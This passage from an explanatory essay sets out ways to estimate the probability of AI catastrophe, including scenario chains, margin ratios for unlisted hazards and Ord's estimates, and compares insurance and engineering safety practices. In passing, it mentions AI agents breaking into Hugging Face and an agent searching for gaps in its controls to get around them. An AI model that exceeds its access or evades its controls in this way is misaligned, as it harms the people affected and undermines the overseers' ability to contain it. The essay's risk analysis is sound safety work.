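2. They trace the steps from the system to the harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to their causes.
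3. They estimate a probability for each step and combine them. If a system has a 50% chance of having a dangerous skill, a 2% chance that someone then misuses it and a 10% chance that serious harm follows, the scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance.
4. They place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, because they do not think the evidence supports a precise figure. The highest band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10.

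Assessors have to consider both harm from a system that fails at its task and harm from one that skillfully does something dangerous. This is better than just counting errors, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so through skill.

The method's report card shows the highest risk level that any scenario received, so that milder scenarios do not dilute the worst one. That helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it does not give the total risk that a margin ratio needs. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%, while the highest single figure is still 1 in 1,000.

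Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their method cannot completely address unknown hazards. They recommend an "ample buffer" but do not give its size. They also explain why the usual calculations from failure rates don't work for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI model that way. New training can change the model's behaviour, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered.

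Estimates are better supported where the harm already happens without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the risk of cyber-attacks without AI, then estimates how AI changes each factor in that risk, using AI systems' scores on hacking tests as indicators. It combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities depend on each other, and samples from the network to get a range of results. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general approach.

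Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million. The yearly loss is $100 million. If AI increases the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the loss becomes $240 million, so AI has added $140 million. An analyst can check the $100 million baseline against police and insurance records, but there is no such baseline for loss of control over an AI system.

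### Calculate the total

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the listed hazards have a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe by the end of 2036. If p is the listed probability, the total is:

P(total) = 1 − (1 − p)^(1 + margin ratio)

The chance of escaping the listed hazards is 1 − p. With a ratio of 4, the formula treats the missed risk as four more sets of hazards, each as dangerous as the listed set and independent of it, and the world has to escape all five sets.

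| Listed risk | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

Simple multiplication gives almost the same results for small risks. But with a listed risk of 10% and a ratio of 9, it gives a total risk of 100%, which would make catastrophe certain. The formula avoids this because it counts a world that suffers two catastrophes only once.

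The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI because many hazards may depend on the same condition. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that the listed hazards cause one if it does. The listed risk is still 10%. With a ratio of 9, catastrophe is 99% likely if AI becomes that powerful, so the total is about 25% instead of 65%. For a listed risk of 2%, the same condition lowers the total only from 18% to 14%.

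The ratio does not always affect the decision. If a government would accept a 1% risk over the decade, a listed risk of 2% is too high even before any margin is added, and a listed risk below 0.1% is acceptable even with a ratio of 9. The choice of ratio matters only when the listed risk is between 0.1% and 1%, and an analyst can report that range without defending a single ratio.

### Compare the result with Toby Ord's estimate

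The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives one of the few explicit probabilities for unforeseen hazards. His estimates are for existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, over the next 100 years. Aird (2020) collected most of the figures in a database of such estimates.

| Human-caused risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
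| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other named risks, such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unforeseen risks | 1 in 30 |

The named risks add up to about 15.6% and the unforeseen ones to 3.3%, so the ratio of unforeseen to named risk is about 0.2. If the named risk were 2%, that ratio would give a total of 2.4%, compared with 9.6% for a ratio of 4.

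The two ratios measure different things. NASA's compares the risk that became clear in hindsight with the risk calculated from specific scenarios. Ord judged each broad category as a whole, so his 1 in 10 for AI may already include routes to disaster he could not describe and some correction for underestimating the ones he could. His unforeseen category covers all human activity, so it is not an estimate for AI.

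Aird points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that it is unclear what "unaligned AI" includes. It might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that make catastrophic mistakes or obey malicious people. A narrower definition leaves more AI hazards outside the category.

It would therefore be wrong to apply 0.2 to a list of detailed scenarios, or to apply 4 to Ord's 10%. Ord also warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors for named and unforeseen risks went in opposite directions, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.9.

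### Whether to use a number at all

The starting probability is much less certain than the ratio. Estimates of catastrophe from AI in Aird's database range from 0.05% to 50%, though they do not all describe the same event. With a ratio of 4, the totals would range from 0.25% to 97%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said of his own estimate, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10.

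Ranking threats by such estimates also tends to exaggerate the one at the top. Suppose five threats are equally dangerous, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 97% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and an overestimated threat will then head the list. titotal (2026) modelled this effect in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* and got the 50,000-fold error in the title, but warns that the analysis is not rigorous. The exact factor depends on how large the errors are, but a margin ratio would multiply any exaggeration in the starting figure.

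*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against basing policy on forecasts of extinction. On this view, governments should prepare for unknown hazards without them. A published figure can also do harm if people forget how weak its basis was and treat it as a measurement.

Wisakanto and colleagues reply that waiting for solid evidence leads people to neglect serious risks. They argue that a rough estimate is enough when the possible harm is very large, and that writing down each step lets critics challenge it.

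Both sides have a point, and a break-even calculation can give each much of what it wants. A $10 billion safeguard against a $1 trillion loss is worth buying if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one percentage point. Officials then only have to judge whether the reduction is larger than that. Some safeguards, such as keeping training systems off the internet, may be cheap enough to justify under almost any estimate. For expensive ones, someone has to make at least a rough judgement of probability, even if it is never written down.

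A margin ratio can also be too precise for the estimate it corrects. A ratio of 4 multiplies a small probability by 5, and the highest likelihood band in Wisakanto and colleagues' method spans a larger factor than that. An analyst who works with tenfold bands could instead move the total up one band, which is equivalent to a ratio of 9.

### Which other practices carry over

Each of the other practices works under a particular condition, and AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

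| Practice | Condition | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve loads | A useful claims history, and a payer who survives the loss | Only for small, frequent losses |
| Exclusions and caps | Somebody else can bear the rest | For an insurer, but not for society |
| Backstops | A government that can still borrow and pay | For severe but survivable losses |
| Strength margins | Load and strength are measurable on one scale | For some parts of a system |
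| Capital floors | A simple measure tracks danger and is hard to manipulate | Partly |
| Planning for common consequences | Different causes have similar effects, and responders can still act | For many disasters |
| Scored foresight | Events are frequent and predictions are clear | For incidents |
| Learning from failure | Failures are survivable, and the next system resembles the last | Partly |

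Insurers could set a load for chatbot errors once they had enough claims, but they would learn little about a catastrophe from those claims. A $10 trillion loss would be more than 12 times the surplus that American property insurers held in 2020. A government could borrow to cover part of such a loss through a backstop that, like the nuclear one, is defined by the type of harm. Extinction would leave no insurer, government or claimant, so a fee for that risk could discourage a developer from taking it but could never compensate anyone.

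**Limits on exposure.** An insurer can exclude AI losses and leave them with its customers. Society as a whole has nobody to pass them to, but it can limit how much depends on any one system. If a country let no AI model run more than a third of its hospitals, a fault in one model could disable at most a third of them, whatever caused the fault. The limit would fail if the models shared the same flaw, or if an AI agent could spread from one hospital to another.

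Adding extra strength works less well for AI controls than for bridges, because an AI agent can search for gaps in its controls. Doubling the strength of one barrier does little if the agent can go around it. Strength margins can also be hard to measure. Anthropic's former buffer had to use computing power as a stand-in for danger. These margins suit simpler parts better, such as an alarm system built to handle twice the expected number of alerts.

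A bank's leverage ratio sets a floor on its capital, whatever risk its models estimate. Regulators could similarly require every developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to isolate its training systems, even if tests found no danger. Wisakanto and colleagues want regulators to move from such crude measures to standardised risk assessments, but a floor would still apply if an assessment missed an unlisted hazard. However, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with less computing power.

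Emergency planners can prepare for consequences such as power cuts, failed payment systems and disease without knowing how AI might cause them. Wisakanto and colleagues group their scenarios under six kinds of breakdown, including failures of critical infrastructure and public health, and planners could start from that list. The preparations have to work without the systems that might fail, so a backup communications network is of little use if the same AI model manages both it and the main network.

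AI incidents are common enough to test a list of hazards against them every year. A developer or regulator could finalize its list in January and ask two outsiders in December to compare it with the year's incidents. If 12 incidents matched an entry and 8 did not, the ratio of unlisted to listed incidents would be about 0.7. This would be the first margin ratio based on AI incidents. The ratio might be higher for catastrophes than for minor incidents, but a rising ratio would still be a sign that the list was becoming out of date.

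The early rockets' risk halved every 40 flights as engineers learned from failures. If AI's risk halved every 40 deployments, but a new generation arrived every 20 deployments and restored the original risk, the risk would never fall below about 70% of its starting level. A complete reset is the pessimistic case, because some lessons carry over between models.

The pace of improvement may also depend on how much priority developers give it. The Shuttle's known risks were falling at a rate that would halve them in about 115 flights, compared with about 770 for the Molniya and Soyuz family. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that NASA gave these risks a higher priority largely because the Shuttle carried people. An AI developer could improve faster by fixing known faults before it trains the next model, but competition gives it a reason to start training without fixing them.
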